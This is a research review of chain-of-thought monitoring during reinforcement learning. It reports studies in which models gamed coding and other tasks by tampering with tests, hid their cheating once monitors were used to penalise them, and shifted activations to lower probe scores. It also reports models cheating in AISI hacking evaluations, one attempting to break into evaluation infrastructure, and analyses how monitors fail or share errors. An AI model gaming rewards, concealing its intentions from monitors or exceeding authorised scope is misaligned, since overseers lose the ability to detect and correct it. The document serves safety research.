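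These results support using a monitor to find faults in a training environment while the model still writes down its plans. They give much less support for concluding that the environment has no faults left when the monitor flags nothing.

### Penalising what the model writes

Flagged reasoning predicts gaming so well that penalising it might also stop the gaming. Baker and colleagues tested this on a less advanced agent in the same kind of coding environment. They instructed the agent not to edit the tests but left it able to do so. They counted a run as cheating if the final code passed every test but failed at least one after they undid the agent's changes to the tests. This measure misses other exploits, such as hard-coded answers, but it needs no monitor.

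In this experiment, the monitor was GPT-4o, which read only the agent's reasoning. During training without a penalty, the agent cheated more and more and was increasingly open about it. About halfway through training, the monitor's recall was almost perfect.

A second agent earned its training reward only if the tests passed and the monitor did not flag its reasoning. This agent wrote more genuine solutions than the first and cheated less. But it still cheated at a substantial rate, and the monitor's recall on the remaining cheating fell almost to zero. The reasoning before a cheating edit now read like ordinary work on the problem.

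For roughly the first quarter of training, the agent trained with a small penalty produced more genuine solutions than the first agent and cheated no more. After that, hidden cheating rose quickly. Baker and colleagues could see the rise only because they had built tasks with a separate measure of cheating. Most real training environments lack such a measure, so a developer using a small penalty there would not know when to stop.

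Another experiment left the reward unchanged and used the monitor to choose among finished answers. The agent kept producing answers until one passed the monitor, up to a limit of 32. With the agent that had never been penalised, cheating answers got through on only a small share of problems throughout training. By the middle of training, though, the monitor often rejected all 32 answers. Producing that many answers takes a lot of compute, but a developer who gets no acceptable answer at least learns that something is wrong. With the penalised agent, the procedure made almost no difference, because the agent's answers already passed the monitor.

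This early evidence, from March 2025, comes from a single prompted monitor and an agent that was behind the frontier even then. The exploit was simple enough to carry out without written planning, and the monitor would probably have caught it if it could have read the agent's actions. Baker and colleagues expect complicated exploits to be harder to hide, but they expect this difficulty to shrink as models manage more without written reasoning. The general finding has held up so far. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites this paper and four later ones for the claim that pressure from a monitor can make reasoning less informative.

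### Penalties and filters in an open environment

OpenAI's training environments are closed, so outside researchers could not check these results directly or try alternatives. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a post by Wong, Engels and Nanda, introduced an open environment in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, solves programming problems of medium and high difficulty. The problem statement names the function that will run the tests, and if the model's code defines a function with the same name, that function replaces the real tests.

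Nobody told the model about this loophole. Before training, it tried to use it, successfully or not, in 0.09% of its responses. It found the loophole within about 100 training steps in every unmonitored run, and the trained models gamed 79% of the test problems. The researchers switched off the model's chain of thought to save money, so their monitors read its answers or its activations. The environment therefore cannot show whether a penalty makes a model stop stating its intentions in its written reasoning, but it does allow a direct comparison between penalising and filtering.

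With perfect labels, penalties reduced gaming to about 0% and filtering reduced it to 0.9%. The models also became better programmers than one trained without the loophole. The remaining 0.9% surprised the researchers because the filter had removed every gamed response from training. They attribute it to responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem. These did not count as gaming, so they passed the filter, and the model learned to replace the tests more and more often.

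Penalties looked clearly better than filtering when the monitors were imperfect. When a probe supplied the flags, none of the three penalised runs started gaming, but one of the three filtered runs did. When Claude Haiku 4.5 supplied the flags, two of the three filtered runs started gaming, while the penalty still gave some protection. Across all the monitors tested, gaming exceeded 20% in four filtered runs and one penalised run.

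Filtering seems to fail when the monitor raises many false alarms. Every discarded response shrinks the batch that the model learns from, so the few gamed responses that the monitor misses carry more weight. Correct answers were rare on these hard problems, so a gamed response that survived the filter could easily have the highest reward in its group. However, filtering harmed the model's coding less than penalising did. At a similar monitor accuracy, filtered models solved about 2 percentage points more of the problems.

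### What changed with more runs

Three runs per setup is a very small sample, because one run can end with no gaming and another with a great deal. Wong and colleagues later repeated the work with ten runs per setup and twice as many training steps. In most runs with penalties from realistic monitors, the model turned to gaming, and these models programmed far worse than a model trained without the loophole.

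The extra runs are probably only part of the reason. In 2025, the probe was trained on examples of this exploit, and the instructions for the language-model judge listed replacing the evaluation function among the things to look for. In the 2026 experiments, the standard probe was trained on general examples of deception, and the judge's instructions described gaming without naming the loophole. The 2026 setup is closer to what developers face, since they rarely know about an exploit before a model finds it. When Wong and colleagues returned to a probe trained on examples of the exploit, taken from three earlier runs, it suppressed gaming again.

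They measured each judge before training on responses with known labels. On the coding task, the results were as follows.

| Judge | Gaming caught | Honest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% |

These figures poorly predicted the results of training. Qwen3 235B and GLM 5.1 started with the same recall and almost the same false alarm rate, but models trained against GLM 5.1, the more capable of the two, solved 19.4% of the test problems after training, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. GLM 5.1's accuracy also fell less during training. Letting the judges reason before they answered helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

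Judges did much worse when the gaming didn't involve tampering. On the medical task, where gaming meant agreeing with a mistaken patient, Qwen3 235B caught 14% of the gaming and flagged 3% of honest answers. On the biography task, where gaming meant inventing details, it caught 29% of the gaming and flagged 25% of honest answers, although that test had only 93 responses.

During training, the model's gaming changed in ways that made the monitors less accurate. With judges, the changes were mostly in how responses were presented, which has no bearing on whether the code works. With probes, the model first drifted towards gaming that the probe already misclassified. Later its activations shifted too, so that the same text received a lower score than it would have with the original model's activations. This shift occurred even though the model received only a numerical penalty and had no access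 to the probe's workings.

Changing judges partway through training may not solve the problem, because training against one judge can also lower the accuracy of others. In three runs trained against Qwen3 235B, that judge's accuracy fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other judges, which were not used in the training, fell by between 30% and 34% on the same responses. Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or better prompts might have done better.

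### Which interventions held up

A light or infrequent penalty didn't stop the gaming, because gaming still increased the model's reward. A heavy penalty suppressed it more often, but the monitor then supplied much of the reward, so a large part of what the model learned was how to satisfy the monitor. In the most extreme setup, which penalised responses in proportion to the probe's score and at twice the value of a correct answer, 40% of runs collapsed into giving almost nothing but wrong answers.

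For probes, filtering worked better than penalising. It completely prevented the shift in activations, which makes sense because the model learns nothing from a discarded response, including how to lower the probe's score. It did not prevent gaming that the probe had misjudged from the start. For language-model judges, filtering worked no better than a penalty.

Training on easier problems reduced gaming with or without a monitor. Without a monitor, every run on the hard problems began gaming, but only 60% of runs on the easy problems did, and those took about 70 steps longer on average to start. When the model can solve the problems, honest work earns reward more often, so gaming has less of an advantage.

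Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the medical and biography tasks. They lowered the flagging threshold, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, filtered with probes, and used a stronger judge. The table shows the change in the gaming rate compared with no monitor.

| Task | Monitor | Standard version | Improved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | Probe | No reduction | Down 22 points |
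| Medical advice | Judge | Some reduction | Down 23 points |
| Biographies | Probe | No reduction | Down 9 points |
| Biographies | Judge | No reduction | Down 86 points |

In the medical task, both improved monitors reduced gaming to the rate of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss in advice quality. The biography probe did poorly because it caught 68% of gaming in the labelled examples but only about 30% of the gaming that appeared during training.

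At the threshold used, the improved medical probe caught 75% of gamed answers in labelled examples but also flagged 48% of honest ones, which would be a very poor result in a normal evaluation. A team that had to read every flagged answer would soon stop using it. It worked as a filter because wrongly discarding an honest answer loses only some training data, which the model can replace. Developers therefore can't tell from a monitor's published error rates whether it is good enough until they have decided what to do with flagged answers.

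These experiments support filtering with a sensitive probe, or penalising with a strong judge, when a developer can check the results against true labels. Wong and colleagues had true labels throughout, and used labelled examples from the tasks themselves to set several of the thresholds. They tested only one small model, and stress that better monitoring does not replace careful design of the training environment.

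### A faulty reward can hide gaming without any monitor

Yan and Hewitt's *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* is evidence that keeping the monitor out of training does not always keep a model's reasoning candid. They trained three open models with rewards that favoured the wrong behaviour, and no monitor affected the training.

There were three tasks:

- In the first, the prompt set a word limit, and the reward went only to answers that exceeded it.
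- In the second, the model compared two responses that people liked equally, one by a Gemini model and one by a Claude model, and earned more for favouring Gemini.
- In the third, it wrote code and earned a reward only if the code passed some of the tests but not all.

For each task, the researchers trained a second copy of each model on the correct reward. Both copies received the same prompts, so a monitor could not succeed by detecting a hint in the prompt.

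The faulty rewards led models to game their tasks, as intended. By the end of training, these models gamed at least 93% of the time on the first two tasks and at least 59% on coding, compared with an average of 5% for the correctly trained copies. GPT-5.6 Luna, a recent model, read the prompt, the stated goal and the reasoning, and judged whether the trained model was pursuing that goal. It flagged only 18% of the gamed responses on average.

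Yan and Hewitt report two g-mean² scores, one for detecting whether a given response was gamed and one for detecting whether the model had trained on the faulty reward. Neither score exceeded 0.34 for any model on any task, and guessing gives 0.25. On the Gemini task, where the reasoning seldom mentioned which company's model had written each response, the scores were 0.04 or lower. Replacing a weaker monitor with GPT-5.6 Luna raised the average slightly, but the gain came from the other two tasks.

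In the word-limit task, the model kept planning in its reasoning to stay within the limit, but its answers could be three times too long. In some of the coding runs, the reasoning shrank to a few uninformative words. Baker and colleagues saw the opposite in ordinary training, where the agent became more open about cheating as it cheated more. The difference may be due to how much planning the gaming requires, since altering a set of tests takes several deliberate steps and favouring one company's responses takes none.

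The monitor in this study could not see the answers. A simple word count would reveal an answer three times as long as the limit, so low scores here mean that the reasoning was uninformative, not that the gaming was undetectable. The rewards were also unusual because each one contradicted the instructions. To check whether this contradiction caused the low scores, Yan and Hewitt removed the word limit from the prompt. The average scores fell slightly further, from 0.21 to 0.19 on one measure and from 0.32 to 0.23 on the other, although they rose for one of the three models.

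As a remedy, they teach the model to write down what it is rewarded for. A language model reads a sample of outputs with their rewards and proposes descriptions of what the reward seems to favour. They keep the description that most improves an untrained model's reward when they add it to the prompt. They then restart training from the beginning with that description in half of the prompts, and train the model to produce the same reasoning without it.

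After this, the monitor's detection rate rose from 18% to 85%, and g-mean² rose by 0.24 on one measure and 0.42 on the other. The models still gamed 79% of the time, down from 87%, so the training mostly made the gaming easier to detect. It also caused more false alarms on correctly trained models, and it requires a second training run. The descriptions may be useful even without that run. According to one, high reward went to responses "exceeding the 1,351-word limit", and a developer who read that would know to fix the reward.

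Other ordinary training choices may affect whether a model's reasoning matches its actions. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, compared two training runs in which a model learned to game coding tasks. The reasoning stopped matching the model's actions in the run with a KL penalty, a common safeguard that keeps a model close to its starting point, but not in the run without one. Since there were only two runs, something other than the penalty may have caused the difference.

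### Reasoning graded by accident

OpenAI had a policy against grading chains of thought during training, partly because of its own results. In May 2026, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, by Carroll, Korbak and colleagues, disclosed that it had happened anyway. A new automated system had searched OpenAI's past training runs and found that some graders, which are language models that score a model's work, had been able to see the model's reasoning. This affected several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, but not GPT-5.5.

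The graders were not told to look for bad intentions, but the concern was that they might lower a response's score for something troubling in its reasoning. That would act as a weak version of the penalty that Baker and colleagues had tested. OpenAI found no clear reduction in monitorability, though it said it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

Redwood Research saw a draft before publication and assessed the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026). OpenAI's case had three main parts:

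- Seeing the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores.
- The models' scores on OpenAI's monitorability tests stayed fairly constant through the affected training. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training and again saw no effect, but it did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In experiments where OpenAI graded reasoning on purpose, various amounts of training failed to change the properties it looked at. All but one of these experiments involved more graded samples than any of the released models.

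Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI. The evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern Redwood's reviewer would otherwise have had about deploying these models. It ruled out a large and obvious effect, which had been a real possibility.

This evidence does not rule out a narrow effect. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case in which a model mentions a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marks down only those runs. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of runs, so this would be about 15 runs in every million (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). Comparing average grades would not reveal such a small effect. The monitorability tests would also miss it, because the model's reasoning would otherwise be unchanged. But the total amount of training is so large that even this share might teach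 the model to stop mentioning such goals.

Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed signs of this kind at around 3%. If it did, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do something harmful, but developers would lose an early warning about the model's aims. Later models trained on its outputs could also fail to show these signs.

More informative evidence would have to come from OpenAI. Redwood Research wants experiments on whether grading makes a model stop mentioning rare, troubling goals, since the existing experiments measured other properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. It also wants to know how much of the variation in rewards came from the grader's access to the reasoning. Knowing the total amount of training would also help, but that figure is commercially sensitive. The review concludes that the case looks reasonable to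 a reader who trusts OpenAI but would not convince one who suspects it of selective reporting.

Anthropic has made the same mistake on a larger scale. According to Redwood Research, graders could see the reasoning in 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Redwood criticised Anthropic for this in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, and praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem. OpenAI later disclosed that reasoning had entered its reward too, which Redwood had been unable to tell from outside despite being well informed.

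Redwood Research also warns against treating accidental grading of chains of thought as the main threat. Models often train on the outputs of earlier models, and grading only a model's answers during training can also change its reasoning. Either could have affected these models more than the small share of runs in which a grader saw the reasoning, and a ban on grading chains of thought would not prevent either one.

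## Do monitors share the errors of the models they watch?

Many of the monitors in these experiments are language models built much like the models they watch. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier AI agent to monitor another as typical. Such monitors may make correlated errors, meaning that they fail on the same cases as the monitored models more often than would happen by chance.

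Monitors can make the same errors as the models they watch because they share training data and methods. For example, if an agent writes a biography with a false date that appears on many websites, a monitor trained on the same websites may accept the date as correct.

A monitor can also share a model's errors if both are trained on the same proxy for human approval. The simulated claw that hovered in front of a ball fooled the person rating it, and a monitor trained on that person's ratings would learn to accept the same trick. A monitor may also accept the model's explanation of what it did despite having all the evidence it needs. This can happen even if the two have no training in common, so switching to a monitor from another developer might not prevent it.

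Shared false beliefs matter most for gaming that resembles an honest mistake, such as invented facts or bad advice. They matter less when an agent deletes a failing test, because the deletion involves no factual error that the monitor could share. The monitor fails to flag that run only if it overlooks the deletion or considers it acceptable.

### A measure of shared mistakes

Two accurate models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right, so raw agreement says little about whether their mistakes overlap. An older measure, error consistency, corrects for this. It takes the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and compares it with the share expected by chance:

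error consistency = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Two models that are each 90% accurate and err independently would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions. For two models that are each 50% accurate, this falls to 50%. A score of 0 means that the models overlap no more than they would by chance, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same questions.

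Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that this measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Their replacement, Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), uses the same formula but counts agreement only when both models choose the same option. Chance agreement is the probability that independent models would both be right, plus the probability that they would pick the same wrong option.

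Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 four-option questions correctly. Chance agreement is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.52. The table compares two possible patterns of mistakes.

| | Mostly the same wrong answers | Different wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | 60 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 16 | 0 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 4 | 20 |
| Only one right | 20 | 20 |
| Error consistency | 0.52 | 0.52 |
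| CAPA | 0.50 | 0.17 |

The difference matters for oversight because a monitor can flag an answer that conflicts with its own, even if both are wrong, but it has no basis for flagging a mistake it shares with the agent.

CAPA also uses the probabilities that a model assigns to each option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, their top choices differ but their predictions are nearly identical. CAPA multiplies the two models' probabilities for each option and adds up the results. The score therefore depends on confidence as well as similarity. A model that gave two options 50% each on every question would score 0 when compared with itself.

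### Judges favour answers like their own

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether language-model judges favour models similar to themselves. They posed 8,707 hard questions from an existing test in both multiple-choice and free-text form. They used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's true accuracy and its similarity to each judge. The 9 judges then marked the 39 models' free-text answers as right or wrong, without an answer key.

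Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to it, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%).

Some of this correlation would appear even if the judges were unbiased, since better models are both more accurate and more similar to a capable judge. When Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for all nine judges. They were generally weaker for larger judges. In the Qwen family, for example, the correlation was 0.60 for the smallest judge and 0.42 for the largest.

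This bias can arise even if the judge has no preference for related models. A judge without an answer key may work out its own answer and compare. If the judge is one of the models in the table above and marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own, the other model would score 76% in the first column and 60% in the second, although it is 70% accurate in both. Some leaderboards exclude a judge from ranking its own outputs, but this would not remove the effect.

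The experiment measured errors about facts and reasoning, so it is direct evidence about monitors that have to spot false claims. It is weaker evidence about monitors that have to detect tampering, because they must recognise an action rather than know an answer.

Differences between models can also help in training. In the same paper, Goel and colleagues fine-tuned stronger models on labels from weaker ones. Across 12 pairs of models, the stronger model improved more on tasks where the two were less alike, presumably because the weaker model's labels contained more information that the stronger model lacked.

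### Are mistakes converging?

Goel and colleagues also found that the mistakes of popular frontier models became more similar as the models became more capable. If this continues, independent overseers will become harder to find just as developers come to rely more on automated oversight.

The trend does not by itself show that common training is to blame. The chance correction treats every question as equally hard, but some are much harder than others. Suppose two unrelated models get every question right in the easier half of a test and 60% right in the harder half. Their errors within the harder half are independent, yet error consistency over the whole test is 0.25. If two better models fail only on the hardest fifth of the questions, where each is right half the time, also independently, accuracy rises from 80% to 90% and error consistency rises to 0.44. CAPA rises from 0.15 to 0.29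 if the wrong answers are spread evenly over three options.

How to improve a monitor depends on which explanation is right. If shared training causes the overlap, a monitor from another developer should help. If some cases are hard for language models in general, switching to one will not help much, and the monitor will need different evidence or a different method.

Two results described earlier suggest that models share failures. In Wong and colleagues' study, training against one judge also made other judges less accurate, and all nine models in Xu's study were far worse than a short program at spotting data leaks. Neither study measured how much more often than chance the judges missed the same cases, so the results show a common weakness but not how strongly the judges' errors are correlated.

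### Errors that models catch only in other people's text

An obvious candidate for a monitor is another copy of the monitored model. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested a simpler case, whether a model corrects a mistake in its own answer. Tsui planted the same error in either the user's message or the model's own unfinished response and kept everything else the same.

One example asks for the sum of 1 + 1 and supplies the answer 3. The model corrected this answer when the user gave it, but ended its turn without comment when the answer appeared as its own. Since the model could correct the mistake, a lack of information does not explain why it failed to do so in the second condition.

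Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time after the user's error and 28% of the time after its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models not trained to reason at length. The errors included wrong answers to trivial questions and faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. For two commercial models from Anthropic, the blind spot was 52.5% (Claude 3.5 Haiku) and 41.4% (Claude Sonnet 4).

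The likely cause is that the models were all trained on data with few corrections. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "however", which often introduce a correction, in several public datasets used for fine-tuning. The typical example in the ordinary datasets contained none, while the typical example in two large datasets written by reasoning models contained 30 and 170. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3% without any training.

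Developers can largely fix this inherited failure. Current reasoning models may have a much smaller blind spot because their training included far more self-correction. The failure is also a reason to give a transcript to a separate monitor instead of asking the agent, in the same conversation, whether it did anything wrong.

Moving the text to a new conversation solves only part of the problem. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same models were shown those mistakes as someone else's, they caught only between 4.3% and 10.8% of them. Planted errors come from another system, so the tested model often knows the correct answer. Natural errors are more likely to reflect gaps in the model's own knowledge, which a copy of the model shares. These tests covered mathematics and facts, so the percentages do not carry over to specification gaming,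 but they suggest that a copy can add little when the problem is missing knowledge.

### What a shared idea of approval would do

The evidence that monitors inherit errors through human approval is less direct. Wong and colleagues' results fit the idea, since their Qwen judge was much worse at catching flattery in medical answers than gaming in code. People like being agreed with, so a judge trained partly on human preferences could have learned to accept flattery. But the judge may also have lacked the medical knowledge to see that the patient was wrong.

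Gao and colleagues' experiments with reward models cannot settle whether monitors share the errors of the models they watch, because the experiments treated their "gold" model as right by definition. Any mistake it passed on to the smaller models trained on its labels counted as correct. If human raters supplied the labels instead, every monitor trained on those labels could inherit the raters' mistakes.

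A cleaner test would train two copies of one model, one on people's ratings and the other on independently verified outcomes, and use both to monitor an agent trained on the same ratings. If the copy trained on ratings missed more of the agent's gaming at the same false alarm rate, the ratings would be the likely cause, since the two monitors would otherwise be identical.

### When the monitor reads the explanation

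In November 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's new frontier model, GPT-6.2 Astra, as a monitor of records from an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, in a security simulation. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes the result. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), the card gives neither the number of records compared nor a cause for the decline in detection.

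With 100 violations in each condition, the margin of error on the 32-point difference would be about 12 points either way. With 20, it would be about 28 points, and the true difference could be small. Neither condition's figure is a miss rate for specification gaming alone, because "violations" also covers cases where an agent exceeds what it was authorised to do without improving any score.

If the difference is real, a lack of evidence didn't cause it, because the monitor still had the actions when it read the reasoning, and extra information can't lower the best score an ideal monitor could achieve. Assuming the records were the same, for at least 32 of every 100 violations GPT-6.2 Astra raised an alarm when it had only the actions but passed the run when it also had the reasoning.

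This may have happened because the monitor was persuaded by a plausible justification in the reasoning. But the reasoning also makes the record longer, and a violation is easier to overlook in a longer text. The monitor might also have become less likely to flag anything, in which case its false alarm rate would have fallen too. *Exame* gives only the rate of missed violations, so the figures do not show whether the monitor became worse at telling violations from permitted behaviour.

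AISI raises the possibility of correlated failures, since models from one family may have similar blind spots. A blind spot for certain actions would not explain the result on its own, because it would have affected the monitor whether or not it saw the reasoning. Similarity could still contribute if related models tend to accept the same justifications. Giving the same records to monitors from other developers, with and without the reasoning, would help test this. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's own models to process the full reasoning, and AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

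Shiromani and Richter's experiment comes closer to isolating persuasion. Reasoning that hid the agent's intent led their monitor to pass 8% of the hacks it could recognise from the actions alone. The effect was much smaller than in AISI's test, and the researchers had altered the reasoning themselves.

Models can produce misleading accounts without such editing. In an April 2025 Anthropic experiment described by *Exame*, researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. But leaving out a hint is not always deceptive. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can shape the written steps without being named, and that other measures rated many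 such explanations as faithful.

Reading the agent's reasoning can also help a great deal when it reveals a plan that the actions hide, as in Baker and colleagues' experiment, where the agent wrote down its plan to get around the tests. But it can hurt detection when the reasoning contains an excuse for something visible in the actions. A developer could run the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, and investigate any run that either check flags. On AISI's records, this would have missed at most 19% of violations, although it would have produced more false alarms than either check alone.

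### When similarity helps

Similarity to the monitored model can also help a monitor, because a monitor has to understand what it reads. Anwar and colleagues split a monitor's error into a failure to predict the model's output and a failure to judge it, and prove that a model monitoring itself has no error of the first kind. Even if the model has learned to reason in a private code, it can still predict what that reasoning will lead to. Anwar and colleagues cite a consistent earlier finding by Stickland and Korbak that a model trained to hide information in its reasoning was its own best monitor.

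The proof applies to a monitor that predicts outputs with the model's own probabilities, given the same prompt and reasoning. A copy of the model asked to review a transcript may not meet this condition, because the new instructions can change its predictions.

Even a monitor that predicts the agent perfectly can misjudge its behaviour. In the earlier example, an outside monitor had an information gap of 0.02 and an elicitation error of 0.03, so it could be up to 32 percentage points less accurate than an ideal monitor. A copy of the agent with the same elicitation error would have no information gap, and the limit would fall to √0.06, or 24 points. But if the copy shared the agent's lenient view of shortcuts and its elicitation error doubled to 0.06, the limit would be √0.12, or 35 points, slightly worse than the outside monitor's.

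*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) tests whether a model can use its inside knowledge in practice. The researchers added an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. The observer has the same weights as the assistant that talks to the user and can draw on the activations behind the assistant's answers. Its only job is to answer questions about the assistant accurately.

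The researchers trained the observer by asking it what the assistant would do next and checking its answers against what the assistant did. They also gave the assistant hidden instructions, such as to talk like a pirate, and trained the observer to identify the trait from the response. In further training, they rewarded the observer for predicting how edits to the prompt would change the assistant's behaviour. None of this training used the kinds of misbehaviour in the final tests, which included sycophancy, lying under pressure and reward hacking.

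The table gives the average AUROC across the tests, with each method answering immediately instead of reasoning first.

| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer with the assistant's weights | 0.907 |
| Same training, but the assistant answers about itself | 0.877 |
| General honesty training | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Separate model reading the assistant's activations | 0.796 |
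| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
| Two larger outside models with the observer's training data | 0.684 and 0.647 |

The original assistant did poorly when questioned about its own behaviour, so having the right weights was not enough. Training the observer revealed information that the assistant did not reliably report and, on average, made the assistant's own transcripts easier for every other method to assess.

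The last row of the table supports the claim that shared weights helped, since larger models did much worse with the same training data. But those models also scored well below the outside monitor that had no such training, so their low scores could instead mean that they were weaker monitors to begin with or that the training harmed them.

The observer's lead also depended on the setup. The transcripts contained none of the assistant's reasoning, which made the task harder for outside monitors. When the methods reasoned before answering, the observer only roughly matched an outside monitor, GLM-5.3. The observer's largest gains were on sycophancy and on answers that shifted with irrelevant information about values, where a single transcript often contains little evidence of the problem. The reward-hacking test had 40 examples, too few for a precise estimate.

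These results are compatible with the evidence that similar judges share mistakes, because the tasks differ. The observer had to report what the assistant did or would have done, and sharing the assistant's weights gives it useful information about that. A judge has to know whether an answer is right, and if it shares weights with the model that wrote the answer, it only repeats that model's mistakes.

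### What a second monitor adds

Developers can combine monitors so that one catches what another misses. How well this works depends on the correlation between their misses, written ρ below. If the monitors miss shares m₁ and m₂ of gamed runs, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂))

If two monitors each miss 10% of gamed runs, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. That share is 1% if their errors are independent, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same runs. At a correlation of 0.5, the second monitor catches 45% of the runs that the first one misses.

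Adding a weaker monitor can help more than adding a stronger one if the weaker one is less similar to the first monitor. If the added monitor misses 20% of gamed runs, and its misses have a correlation of 0.1 with the first monitor's, the joint miss rate falls to 3.2%.

False alarms change too. The next table uses the earlier example of 100,000 runs, 2,000 of them gamed, and assumes that each monitor wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. The correlation applies to both misses and false alarms.

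| | Gamed runs missed | Honest runs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 200 | 4,900 | 27% |
| Either of two flags the run, independent errors | 20 | 9,555 | 17% |
| Either of two flags the run, correlation 0.5 | 110 | about 7,200 | 21% |
| Both must flag the run, independent errors | 380 | 245 | 87% |
| Both must flag the run, correlation 0.5 | 290 | about 2,570 | 40% |

Two monitors with independent errors can be combined to miss very little, by flagging whatever either one flags, or to raise few false alarms, by flagging only what both flag. Both options work less well when the monitors' errors are correlated. If both monitors must agree, a correlation of 0.5 produces about ten times as many false alarms as independent errors would.

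Adding more monitors may not help either. A correlation of 0.5 could arise if about 5.3% of gamed runs use an exploit that no monitor of this type can detect, and each monitor independently misses 5% of the rest. Two such monitors together would miss 5.5% of gamed runs, and three would still miss 5.3%. Three independent monitors with the same overall miss rate of about 10% each would together miss only 0.1%.

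A developer can estimate the correlation by running both monitors on the same labelled set of gamed runs. For two monitors with equal miss rates and yes-or-no verdicts, error consistency and CAPA on those runs both equal ρ. The estimate depends on the quality of the labels. If the people or models that assembled the set also overlooked the invisible exploit, the set would contain only the other gamed runs. Each monitor would miss 5% of those runs and both would miss 0.25%, as expected if their errors were independent. The measured correlation would therefore be 0, although the true correlation was 0.5.

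## What has been observed in frontier training, testing and deployment

In an experiment, researchers usually know which runs contain gaming because they planted it or labelled the runs themselves. Nobody has a complete record of gaming by a frontier model doing real work, so developers and outside evaluators can report only the cases that a monitor, an employee or a user caught, and try to estimate how many went undetected.

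### Cheating in capability tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well frontier models can hack. In each task, the model must find a "flag", a string of letters and numbers hidden in a simulated computer system, and may attack only certain targets. In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* described how models had broken these limits.

AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or against the rules, and the model takes it as a shortcut to the goal. The action doesn't have to succeed, and the model doesn't have to intend deception. Nobody prompted the models to cheat.

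AISI checked runs in bulk with a language model that read each run's reasoning and actions and labelled both the whole run and individual steps. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms. They estimated its miss rate by running it on examples of cheating that people had identified by hand.

Every model AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs. Some searched the internet for solutions, some attacked systems other than the target, and some probed the evaluation software for the answer. Cheating did not consistently increase or decrease with capability. AISI suspects that how often a model cheats depends on the details of its training as well as its capability.

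AISI describes its rates as lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some cheating. This holds only if the monitor missed more cheating runs than the number of honest runs it wrongly flagged. Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs and the monitor catches 80 of them. If it also flags 5% of the 900 honest runs, it reports 125 cases, which is more than the true number. If it flags 0.5% of them, it reports about 85. AISI's work on false alarms makes the second situation more likely, but AISI does not give either error rate as a number. AISI's estimate of the miss rate may also be too low, since people tend to find the more obvious cheating.

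A security alert revealed one case without anyone having to read the transcript. A configuration mistake had made a task impossible, and the model kept looking for a way around the problem. It eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off the alert. The attempt failed, though AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

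AISI's staff also review transcripts by hand for every capability result they publish. To the best of their knowledge, no model has cheated its way to a published score without being caught, but they would not know about a cheat that both they and the monitor missed.

### What models write and admit

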